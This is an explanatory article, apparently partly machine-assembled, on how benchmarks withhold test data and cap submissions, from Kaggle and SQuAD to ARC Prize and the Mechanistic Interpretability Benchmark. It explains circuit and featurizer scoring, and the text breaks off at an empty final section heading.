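# Hidden Test Sets and Submission Limits in Interpretability Benchmarks

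## Held-out data, leaderboards and interpretability methods

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. An interpretability benchmark is a shared set of tasks, data and scoring rules that researchers use to compare their methods. Some benchmarks keep part of their test data secret. Researchers upload an entry, and the organiser tests it on the secret data and returns only the score. Many organisers also limit how often a person or team can submit. This arrangement comes from machine-learning competitions, where it is meant to stop entrants from fitting their work to the test. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes secret test data for methods for studying the internals of language models.

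### Splits and overfitting

A machine-learning program learns from one set of examples, the training set, and researchers then measure it on examples they kept back, the test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes this split as the "one simple trick" the field depends on. Researchers can do anything they like with the training set, and they rank the resulting programs by their performance on the test set.

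The test is meant to estimate generalisation, meaning how well the program will do on data it has never seen. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, explain that this works only if the training and test sets are drawn independently from the same source. A program may rely on patterns that have nothing to do with the real cause of the right answer. If the test items come from the same source as the training items, those patterns recur with about the same strength, so the test score is a reasonable guide to further data from that source but a much poorer guide to data from anywhere else.

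Most projects need a third portion of the data, called a validation set. Researchers usually build dozens of versions of a program, with different settings, and keep the best. If they choose by the test score, the test items have helped to shape the program and no longer count as unseen. So they choose by the validation score and save the test set for one measurement at the end.

Skipping that precaution leads to overfitting, in which a program fits quirks of particular items instead of patterns that hold for other items. Suppose a researcher builds a lie detector for a language model and tests it on 20 statements, and it labels 14 correctly, or 70 percent. The researcher then makes thirty small changes, such as lowering the threshold slightly or removing one training example, and rescores the detector on the same 20 statements after each. None of the changes improves the detector in general.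 Each flips the label on one or two statements, making it wrong as often as right. But the researcher keeps a change only when the score rises, and five of the changes happen to correct one statement each, which brings the score to 19 out of 20, or 95 percent.

On 20 new statements, those five changes are as likely to hurt accuracy as to improve it, so the detector should get about 14 right, as it did at the start. The 25-point improvement is specific to the original 20 statements. Perhaps one of them sat just below the old threshold and another contained an odd word. The researcher never trained on the test items and could have chosen the changes from the scores alone, without reading the items.

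Every new evaluation could in principle use freshly drawn data, but Sculley and colleagues recount that researchers made one draw, published it and treated it as the standard split for everyone. The image collections MNIST and ImageNet are famous examples. Sharing a split made results easy to reproduce and compare, but it also let anyone score anything on the test set as often as they liked. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statistical theory called instead for locking the test set in a vault.

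### Activation patching on one sentence

An entry in an interpretability competition is an explanation of another program. Scoring it requires a more complex setup than scoring an entry in an ordinary competition, which is a program that predicts something, such as the animal in a photograph.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides interpretability techniques into those that only read activations and those that change them and measure the effect on the output. Reading activations shows what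 information is present at some point in the network, but only changing them shows whether the model uses that information.

The standard way to change activations is activation patching. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. To find out which parts of the network produce that answer, a researcher writes a second sentence that changes only the giver's name, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which makes the right answer "John". The experiment then takes three runs.

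1. Run the model on the altered sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence and record how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John".
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the altered sentence, and record the gap between the two names again.

Suppose the gap is +3 on the original sentence and −3 on the altered one. If the patched run still gives +3, swapping that activation alone doesn't affect the choice of name. If the gap falls to +1, the swap accounts for 2 of the 6 points between the two sentences. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the choice happens.

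Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that how to read the map depends on the direction of the copying. Copying from the altered run into the original run, as above, tests which activations the model needs to keep its answer. Copying the other way tests which ones are sufficient to restore the answer once it has gone. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can supply the answer, disabling one changes nothing, but restoring one is enough to bring the answer back. This happens in practice on sentences like the one about Mary and John. When researchers disable an important component, a normally inactive backup takes over part of its work.

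The altered sentence matters just as much, because patching can only locate whatever differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda list several alterations, which for Mary and John come out like this:

| Altered sentence | What patching can then locate |
|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | Which name is the answer, and its place in the sentence |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | Which name is the answer, but not its place, which stays the same |
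| When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to | Whatever depends on one name occurring twice |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave an apple to | All the components that matter to the task |

A patching result therefore supports claims only about the kind of sentences used to produce it. Interpretability researchers need held-out data because an explanation worked out on one batch of sentences may fail on the next.

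### What entrants submit and how organisers score it

One common kind of entry is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. To find one, researchers typically use patching, or a faster approximation, to estimate how much each connection matters. They average the estimates over many pairs of sentences and keep the connections that matter most. To score the result, the organiser fixes everything outside the circuit at its values from the altered sentence and lets only the circuit respond to the original. If the circuit carries out the task, the model should still answer "Mary".

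The usual measure is faithfulness. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define it as a ratio:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit active − gap on the altered sentence) / (gap for the whole model − gap on the altered sentence)

With the numbers above, the whole model moves from −3 to +3, a change of 6. If the circuit alone moves from −3 to +1.5, it recovers 4.5 of the 6, so its faithfulness is 0.75. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole model's change exactly.

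Circuits depend heavily on the data used to find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample. They resampled their data 100 times and reran the whole search on each version. They also reworded prompts and varied the settings, and nearly all of these changes produced very different circuits. Wu and colleagues studied the effect of wording on circuits in GPT-2, a small language model, using a task where the verb must agree with a singular or plural noun. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

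A circuit that changes when researchers draw a new sample of the same kind of sentences has a different problem from one that changes with the wording. The first has picked up accidents of the sample, as the lie detector did. The second may be accurate for the sentences it was found on, with the model handling other wordings through a different mechanism.

Another kind of entry is a featurizer, a function that converts an activation into features that can be changed one at a time, then converts the result back into an activation. This is useful because the individual numbers in an activation seldom correspond to a concept a person would recognise. The entrant also names the features that supposedly represent a step in the task. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the scoring with addition. The hypothesis is that the model carries a one when it adds 17 + 25, whereas 30 + 47 involves no carrying.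 The organiser runs the model on 17 + 25 but sets the supposed "carry" features to the values they take for 30 + 47. If the entrant has found the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

A detector uses a model's activations to classify text, for instance as a lie or a harmful request. The simplest is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. The organiser can score a detector by comparing its outputs with labels, without changing the model's internals. Detectors also pick up quirks of particular data sets. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes can rely on spurious correlations and flag honest answers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*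 (2026) reports that a threshold set on one data set does not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

### Hidden test sets, leaderboards and final sets

A hidden test set is data that the organiser uses to score entries and that entrants never see. In a benchmark that also has public splits, it is called the private split. Keeping it hidden requires hosted scoring, in which the organiser runs the evaluation on its own machines and returns only the score. In a shared task built on MIB, entrants could use the private test set only by uploading a circuit or featurizer to the leaderboard, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

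A submission limit is a separate rule that caps how many entries a person or team may have scored in a given time. An organiser can hide the data without setting a limit. The researcher with the lie detector could then try all thirty changes in an afternoon without seeing any of the statements.

A running leaderboard shows the ranking while entries are still coming in, so entrants can use it to adjust their methods. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* (2026) describes how its team did this in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. Teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes. EleutherAI's team had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week, many of them more to test a hypothesis than to climb the ranking, and it changed its leading method whenever it learned something from a result.

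The placings in that contest depended on a separate, hidden final set. The organiser uses a final set only once, after entries close, so no entrant has already received a score on it. Entrants receive scores on a running leaderboard's items for weeks before the closing date, though the items themselves may be just as secret.

Adaptive querying means using the scores already received to choose the next submission. Suppose Ana and Ben each submit ten circuits. Ana builds all ten before she sees any score. Ben builds one, reads its score, changes whatever seems to have lowered it and submits again. Only Ben is querying adaptively. Ana's best score slightly overstates her circuit's quality because it is the highest of ten, but her circuits don't depend on the hidden items. Ben's tenth circuit does depend on them, through the nine earlier scores, and how much he can learn about them this way can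 be analyzed mathematically.

### The argument for hiding test data

The case for the whole arrangement comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Researchers tune their methods on whatever they can score.
2. Tuning on test items inflates the scores on those items.
3. Hiding the items and rationing the scores prevents this tuning.
4. So scores on hidden items track real progress.

Sculley and colleagues, drawing on more than a decade of competitions at Kaggle, argue that teams will exploit anything that gives them an advantage on the leaderboard, whether or not they know they are doing it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeated adaptive use of a held-out set can easily lead to overfitting to that set. Mueller and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they offer a public test set for quick experiments and hope that the private one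 will be the measure of the state of the art.

"Real progress" in the conclusion can mean that a method would score about as well on new items of the same kind. It can also mean that the method's explanations are correct, which is a stronger claim. Later sections cover whether each premise holds and which of these two claims a score on a hidden test set can support.

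## How Kaggle, CodaLab and later platforms withhold test data

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has the best-known running leaderboard. In its original format, entrants download the test inputs and submit predictions, so only the correct answers stay secret. CodaLab, an open-source platform popular with academic organisers, can also hide the inputs because it runs each entrant's program on the hidden data.

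### One entry on Kaggle

Suppose a hospital group wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month of discharge, and gives Kaggle the records of 10,000 past patients as test data. Kaggle publishes the records but not the outcomes. It randomly selects 3,000 patients for the running leaderboard and reserves the other 7,000 for the final ranking. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for Kaggle entrants, explains that everyone receives the whole test set without being told which records belong to which part. For time-series data, Kaggle splits by date instead.

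An entrant called Dana would go through these steps:

1. She trains a program on a separate set of patients whose outcomes she knows, then uses it to predict the outcome for all 10,000 test patients.
2. She uploads a file with her 10,000 predictions. Kaggle lets her do this only a few times a day, commonly five.
3. Kaggle compares the file with the hidden outcomes. She has 2,430 of the 3,000 right, and 5,600 of the 7,000.
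4. The running leaderboard shows 81 percent, from the 3,000. Kaggle keeps the other score, 80 percent, to itself.
5. She changes her program and submits again, for weeks or months.
6. Before the deadline she picks a few of her entries, usually two, to stand as her final ones.
7. Kaggle ranks the teams by their scores on the 7,000, using the better of each team's chosen entries.

Dana never receives a score on the 7,000, so if tuning has inflated her place on the running leaderboard, she loses that advantage in the final ranking.

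Making her choose a few entries limits a different kind of luck, the advantage of having many entries scored. Suppose she has submitted 100 programs, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent. On 7,000 patients, chance typically moves a score by about half a point. If the programs made independent errors, the best of the 100 would score about 81.2 percent, and the better of two picked in advance would average under 80.3. Programs from one team share many of their errors, so the real difference would be smaller, but a team with more entries would still have more chances of a lucky score. Some organisers accept this advantage. In DrivenData's *Increase submissions limit*, a forum thread about a contest on another platform, the organiser confirms that every submission counts and that each team automatically gets its best private score.

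The original format has a weakness because Dana has the patients' records. She could pay a doctor to guess the outcomes from them, or use them as extra training material, without using up a submission. According to Packt, Kaggle has prevented this in some competitions by publishing only a few sample test items and swapping in the real ones when an entrant submits. Entrants have to submit a program because they don't have the real test items to make predictions about.

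### The hidden test in SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has withheld its test set since 2016. Each question is about a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is a stretch of text from that passage. Teams can download the training and development sets from SQuAD's website, but they have to submit their model to get a score on the test set. In the original version, the development set has 10,570 questions and the hidden test set 9,533.

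*CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) explains that running other people's programs is awkward because each one expects different commands and needs different software, and some consist of several programs that run in sequence. CodaLab handles this by having the submitting team do a trial run first.

1. The team uploads its code and trained model to CodaLab and runs them on the public development questions. CodaLab records the files, the exact command and the software environment.
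2. The team tags the resulting predictions as an official entry.
3. A script belonging to the organisers finds the tag and repeats the recorded run with one change. It replaces the development questions with the hidden ones, which the team has no permission to open.
4. A scoring program compares the new predictions with the hidden answers and sends the result to the leaderboard.

The sample settings in CodaLab's documentation allow five submissions per person every 24 hours, and organisers can also cap the total. The leaderboard shows each entrant's latest submission, not the best one, so an entrant who keeps trying small variations risks replacing a good score with a worse one.

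Hiding the questions makes failures hard to fix. Occasionally a program works on the public questions but crashes on the hidden ones. The organisers then have to send the team the error report by hand, unless they are willing to make the hidden-set predictions public. The report can contain the text that caused the crash, so sending it may reveal a test item.

The stored programs also let researchers test old entries on new data. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues wrote four new test sets and ran more than 100 old SQuAD entries on them with the original settings. They measured F1, which scores an answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct answer. On the new Wikipedia questions, scores differed from the original ones by only 1.5 points on average. The team found no evidence of overfitting to the hidden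 test set, in line with earlier work on Kaggle contests.

Other kinds of text gave a different result, with average scores falling by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their scores dropped by 3 points at most. The SQuAD leaderboard scores accurately reflected performance on Wikipedia questions but were much higher than the programs' scores on product reviews. If the organisers had collected only predictions, running this experiment would have required tracking down each team and its code.

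### CodaLab's successor and EvalAI

CodaLab is the name of two separate systems. SQuAD used CodaLab Worksheets, a general tool for running and recording experiments. CodaLab Competitions was a website for contests. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015) describes how organisers there could either collect results that entrants had computed on their own computers or run everyone's code on identical cloud machines.

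CodaLab Competitions stopped accepting new contests in September 2025 and stopped processing submissions on January 20, 2026 (Letournel, 2026, *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*). The old contests remain online to read and download, and organisers can move them to Codabench, the same team's newer platform, which accepts CodaLab's contest files. Codabench added 519 public competitions in 2025 and was receiving more than 1,000 submissions a day by December, according to its newsletter for that year.

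Codabench runs small jobs of up to 20 minutes each for free, which suits contests that collect predictions. Organisers who want to run entrants' code are expected to supply their own machines and connect them to the website through a job queue.

EvalAI, another open-source platform, can divide the work in a similar way. *The CausalBench challenge* (2023) describes a contest on identifying which genes regulate each other. Entrants packed their code and the software it needed into a container, a bundle that should run the same way on any suitable computer, and sent it to EvalAI. EvalAI stored the container and queued the job. The organisers' own system then collected it, extracted the code, archived a copy and ran the code in a fresh environment on rented cloud machines. Rebuilding the environment each time also avoided a problem from earlier contests, where entrants had accidentally sent containers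 built for the wrong type of processor.

*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) compares seven platforms, of which only CodaLab and EvalAI were open source. An organiser with sensitive test data can install an open-source platform on their own premises and check exactly how it scores entries. Kaggle's advantage was its larger audience, with 10 million registered users and typically 1,200 entries per contest, compared with 120,000 users and 30 entries for CodaLab.

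### Predictions, code or a trained artefact

Organisers can ask entrants for predictions, the code that makes them, or a trained artefact. An artefact is a finished object, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), that organisers load into their own program. A circuit also counts, since it is a list of components and connections. The type of submission affects what each side learns and how an entrant might cheat.

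| | Predictions on visible inputs | Code | Trained artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the entrant sees | All the test inputs, and scores | Scores, plus anything the code manages to send out | Scores |
| What the organiser receives | Answers to these items only | A working method that can run on new data | A finished result that can run on new data, but not the method that produced it |
| Cost to the organiser | Almost nothing | Computers, security and technical support | Computers, and a fixed format that every entry has to fit |
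| Cheating that remains possible | Labelling the inputs by hand, or training on them against the rules | Smuggling out test data through logs, the internet or the score | Hiding code in the file, if the format allows it |

Running submitted code can be expensive, so a submission limit in such contests also keeps the computing bill down, whatever its effect on overfitting. *Advances in MetaDL* (2022) reports that every submission to the MetaDL contest, which CodaLab hosted, ran for two hours on a machine with four graphics processors. A team submitting five times a day would use 40 processor-hours daily. *Challenge design roadmap* (2024) includes the plan for another CodaLab contest, whose organisers set aside 20 machines with one graphics processor each. They also had a cloud grant worth about 91,575 processor-hours for preparation and follow-up experiments, and university engineers to look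 after the platform.

Code is also the hardest kind of entry to police, because the entrant's program handles the secret data directly. It could copy the hidden questions into its log or send them to a website. Organisers can prevent both by hiding the logs and cutting off internet access, but they still have to return a score, which can leak information. For example, an entrant could write a program that answers everything wrongly if the first hidden question mentions a city. The entrant could then infer from a score of zero that it does. Each such check reveals very little and uses up a submission.

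A circuit can't do any of this, because a list of connections can't inspect a sentence and react to it. Files of model weights need more care, since some common formats can run code when someone opens them. The drawback of artefacts is that the organiser has to choose the format of entries in advance, which excludes methods that produce anything else.

Entrants can query adaptively whether they submit a file of predictions, a program or a circuit, because they can revise any of these after each score.

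### ARC Prize's public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs contests on the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks. It is unrelated to the AI2 science questions and to the Alignment Research Center. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses small games without instructions.

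ARC Prize runs its contests on Kaggle, where entrants submit code, and divides its data into three tiers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the two secret sets for ARC-AGI-2, and eWeek gives the size of the public evaluation set. The figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from the organisation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Set | Who has access | Main use | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
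|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice and demonstration | 120 evaluation puzzles, plus training puzzles | 25 games |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and companies' servers during testing | Scoring commercial models; running leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 | 120 puzzles | 55 games |
| Private | ARC Prize and a few trusted partners | Final contest ranking | 120 puzzles | 55 games |

In 2024 ARC Prize scored contest entries on the private set. In 2025 it moved the running leaderboard to the semi-private set and reported scores on the private set only once, after the contest closed. The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, about ten per team over seven months, and the winner solved 24 percent of the private set. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes their program working through all 240 secret puzzles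 on Kaggle's hardware. This resembles Dana's contest, where one submission covers both parts of the test and she sees her score on only one.

The semi-private set exists to test commercial models such as GPT and Claude. An entry on Kaggle runs with no internet connection, so the puzzles stay on Kaggle's machines. Companies don't release the weights of their leading models, so the only way to test one is to send the puzzles to the company's servers. The company could then store them and, deliberately or not, train its next model on them. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that this risk kept closed models out of the 2024 contest, and that the organisation added the semi-private set when it opened a separate leaderboard for those models. In September 2026, ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, according to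 its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain the test data, but acknowledges that some of it may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. Models could train on the public puzzles, so they should do relatively better on those. If the difference shrinks, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked.

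This check depends on ARC Prize knowing how hard the two sets are. In 2024 it ran the winning program from the 2020 contest, and the program solved 39 percent of the public evaluation puzzles but only 17 percent of the semi-private ones. ARC Prize could not say whether the cause was overfitting, small samples or easier public puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. According to the benchmark's paper, ARC Prize made the public games easier on purpose, but according to the current testing policy, they are harder than the semi-private ones and models should score higher on the secret games.

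### Publishing code before the final score

ARC Prize's 2026 rules require entrants to publish their code under an open licence before they receive official scores on the private set. Otherwise, a team could wait for its result, decide that its winning method was worth more than the prize money, and keep it secret. Publishing first also lets others inspect the method before anyone knows whether it won. On the ARC-AGI-2 track, entrants in line for a prize are disqualified if they don't publish, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers extra prizes to teams that publish by dates in June and September, while the contest is still running, so that rivals can build on their work.

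Submissions have grown much larger since the early Kaggle contests. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four graphics processors and run for up to twelve hours without internet access. It scored 87.22 on the running leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private set in the final results of December 4, and the winner reached 91.25 percent.

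### When secret items resemble public ones

High scores on a secret test set can also come from training on close imitations of it. Chollet and colleagues argue that this is already happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A company can have a model generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. If the private puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones, the model will have trained on something close to most of them, even if no item has leaked.

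Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model the grids as plain numbers, without naming the benchmark or mentioning colours, but its reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that the model was trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much that training raised the model's score, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect.

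The ARC-AGI-3 designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, whereas benchmarks usually draw training and test items from the same source. A private score therefore measures how well a system handles unfamiliar games, and entrants can learn much less about that score by testing on the public games. Results can be uneven even among the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how researchers used three of them to develop instructions and tools for Claude Opus 4.6. With one set of these aids, the model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of another game but stayed at 0 on a further game.

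## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its private split

Mueller and colleagues presented the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Its two tracks are separate competitions with their own rules. The circuit track compares ways of finding circuits, and the featurizer track compares featurizers. Entrants upload trained artefacts rather than predictions. The organisers test each circuit or featurizer on the private split and post its score on a public leaderboard.

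### Tasks, models and splits

Both tracks use the same four tasks, and the featurizer track adds a fifth, RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues chose the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks because researchers had already studied them at length, and the two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had not. The sizes below come from the conference version of the paper.

| Task | Example | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
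|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | "What is 13 plus 25?" | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | "What is 64 minus 27?" | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI2 science questions, easier | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four options | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
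| AI2 science questions, harder | The same format | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| RAVEL (featurizers only) | "Paris is in the continent of" | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | none listed |

The language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75 percent of the answers right, because a model that can't do a task has no successful mechanism to explain. This leaves 11 pairings in the circuit track. Only Llama qualifies on the harder AI2 questions, with 79 percent.

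The private items differ from the public ones more in some tasks than in others. For the indirect object task, Mueller and colleagues collected 43 sentence templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and divided them into four groups, one for each split. No name or template in the private split appears in a public one, so a circuit that works only for particular names should score lower on the private split. The private AI2 questions come from the same published collection as the public ones, so they may not really be secret, a problem the next section discusses. The multiple-choice task has so little data that each private question accounts for two percentage points of accuracy.

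### How a circuit gets its score

A team entering the circuit track goes through these steps:

1. It saves its circuits in a repository on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, with one folder for each pairing of model and task.
2. In each folder it puts either nine circuits or a single file of importance scores, with one number for each component or connection. The nine circuits may keep at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the model's connections.
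3. It enters a link to the repository and a name for the method on the leaderboard's submission page.
4. The organisers check the format and put the entry in a queue. If the team sent importance scores, they build the nine circuits themselves by keeping the top-scoring parts at each size.
5. They run the circuits on the private items and add the result to the leaderboard.

Teams don't have to cover all 11 pairings to enter the contest that BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, built on MIB. The contest rules, *Shared Task* (2025), allow partial entries that include at least two models.

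Some methods select connections, while others select whole components or single neurons, so MIB's size limits count everything in connections. A component counts as all the connections that lead out of it, and a fraction of its neurons counts as the same fraction of those connections. For example, if a component has 100 outgoing connections, using a quarter of its neurons adds 25 connections to the circuit's size.

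### Faithfulness at nine sizes

The faithfulness of a circuit C, written f(C), is the ratio introduced earlier, the share of the whole model's change in the logit gap that the circuit recovers.

This ratio describes one circuit, but MIB is meant to compare methods, and a method can produce circuits of any size. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve for each method, and MIB summarises the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. If k is the share of connections kept and C_k is the method's circuit of that size,

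CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. In practice the organisers approximate the areas by adding up strips between the sizes they have measured.

Here is a made-up example with two methods and four points each.

| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

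Each strip's area is its width times the average height at its two ends. For method A:

- CPR = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.06
- CMD = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26

For method B:

- CPR = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.90
- CMD = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10

Method A has the better CPR score and method B the better CMD score. At 50 percent, method A's circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. Leaving them out improves the CPR score but worsens the CMD score, because a circuit that outperforms the model is not an accurate copy of it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model do well and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

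Mueller and colleagues therefore build different circuits for the two metrics. A connection's importance score is positive if the connection helps the right answer and negative if it hurts. They keep the connections with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD, so that the CMD circuit also includes harmful connections.

Randomly chosen circuits get a CPR of about 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is only slightly better than random. The 0.25 figure fits a faithfulness curve that stays near 0 until the circuit includes half the model's connections, then rises in a straight line to 1, which is the whole model's faithfulness by definition. CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, which a person would have the best chance of understanding. Circuits with up to 1 percent of the connections account for only a hundredth of the curve's width.

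CPR has no upper limit and reaches 3.20 in one pairing, so a plain average across tasks would depend too much on a few columns. The leaderboard shows the plain average and a second overall score, calculated after a sigmoid function maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. A CPR of 3.2 becomes 0.96 and a CPR of 1.0 becomes 0.73.

### A model with a known circuit

A high faithfulness score doesn't prove that a circuit contains the right connections. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check whether a circuit is complete without knowing the true one, so the circuit track includes a fifth model, based on an earlier project called InterpBench. They trained this small six-layer network for 70 hours to identify indirect objects through a circuit they had specified in advance.

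On this model the score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

Methods rank differently on the model with the known circuit than on MIB's other scores. Several of MIB's baselines are versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation of patching. For each connection, EAP takes the difference between the activations on the two sentences and multiplies it by the slope of the logit gap, which indicates how much a small change there would matter. A slope measured at one point can mislead, so the variant EAP-IG-inputs averages the slopes at several points between the two inputs. It beats plain EAP on CPR in all 11 pairings, but on the model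 with the known circuit it scores 0.71, below plain EAP's 0.73 and the lowest of the five EAP variants listed. Another variant, EAP-IG-activations, scores highest of the five, at 0.81. This is only one small model and one task, but it is the only place in the circuit track where ground truth exists.

### How a featurizer gets its score

In the featurizer track, each task comes with a simple program that describes how a model might solve it. For addition, the program adds the units digits, sets a variable called "carry" to 1 if the total is ten or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. The entrant claims that certain features of an activation serve as this variable.

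To test the claim, the organisers make the same swap in the program and in the language model. The earlier example gave 17 + 25 the carry from 30 + 47, and the swap also works in the other direction. When the program and the model run on 30 + 47 with the carry from 17 + 25, their answers should change from 77 to 87.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the program's answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the strongest baseline, learns from example pairs which directions in an activation to swap. For the carry in Llama, its accuracy averages 54 percent across all layers, including those where the carry may not yet exist, and reaches 65 percent in its best layer. Swapping the entire activation, without any featurizer, averages 35 percent. A complete swap can bring in the other sum's digits along with its carry, but the program's answer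 requires the original digits to stay.

The other programs are equally short. For multiple choice, the program first finds the position of the correct option, such as third, and then looks up the letter at that position. The organisers can test the position and the letter separately by changing the order of the options or the letters. For RAVEL, the variables are a city's continent, country and language, and it should be possible to replace the features for one without changing the others.

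An entry must contain the trained featurizer, the inverse that turns altered features back into an activation, and the indices of the features that supposedly represent the variable. Sparse autoencoders, a popular type of featurizer, express an activation as a small number of active features. This loses some information, which the organisers add back.

Teams must also supply Python code if their featurizer is not a standard type or if the intervention location varies between items, which makes the track a mix of artefacts and code. A script that picks the right token has to read each private item, so this track also carries the risks of running an entrant's program on hidden data.

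### Two submissions a week

MIB's submission limit is strict compared with those of the contests described so far. Under the BlackboxNLP rules, a user may submit twice a week, and entries that fail the format check don't count. Under the same rules, entrants should try their methods on the public validation and test sets before using the leaderboard. The call for entries appeared on May 14, 2025, and closed on August 1, so a user who submitted twice every week could have had about 22 entries scored. At Kaggle's common limit of five a day, a user could reach that number in five days.

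Such a low submission limit is tolerable because researchers can score a circuit on the public test set as often as they like. If the public set resembles the private one closely enough, they learn most of what they would have learned from a submission. The limit slows adaptive querying of the private split, but researchers can still tune on the public one without restriction.

### Public and private scores compared

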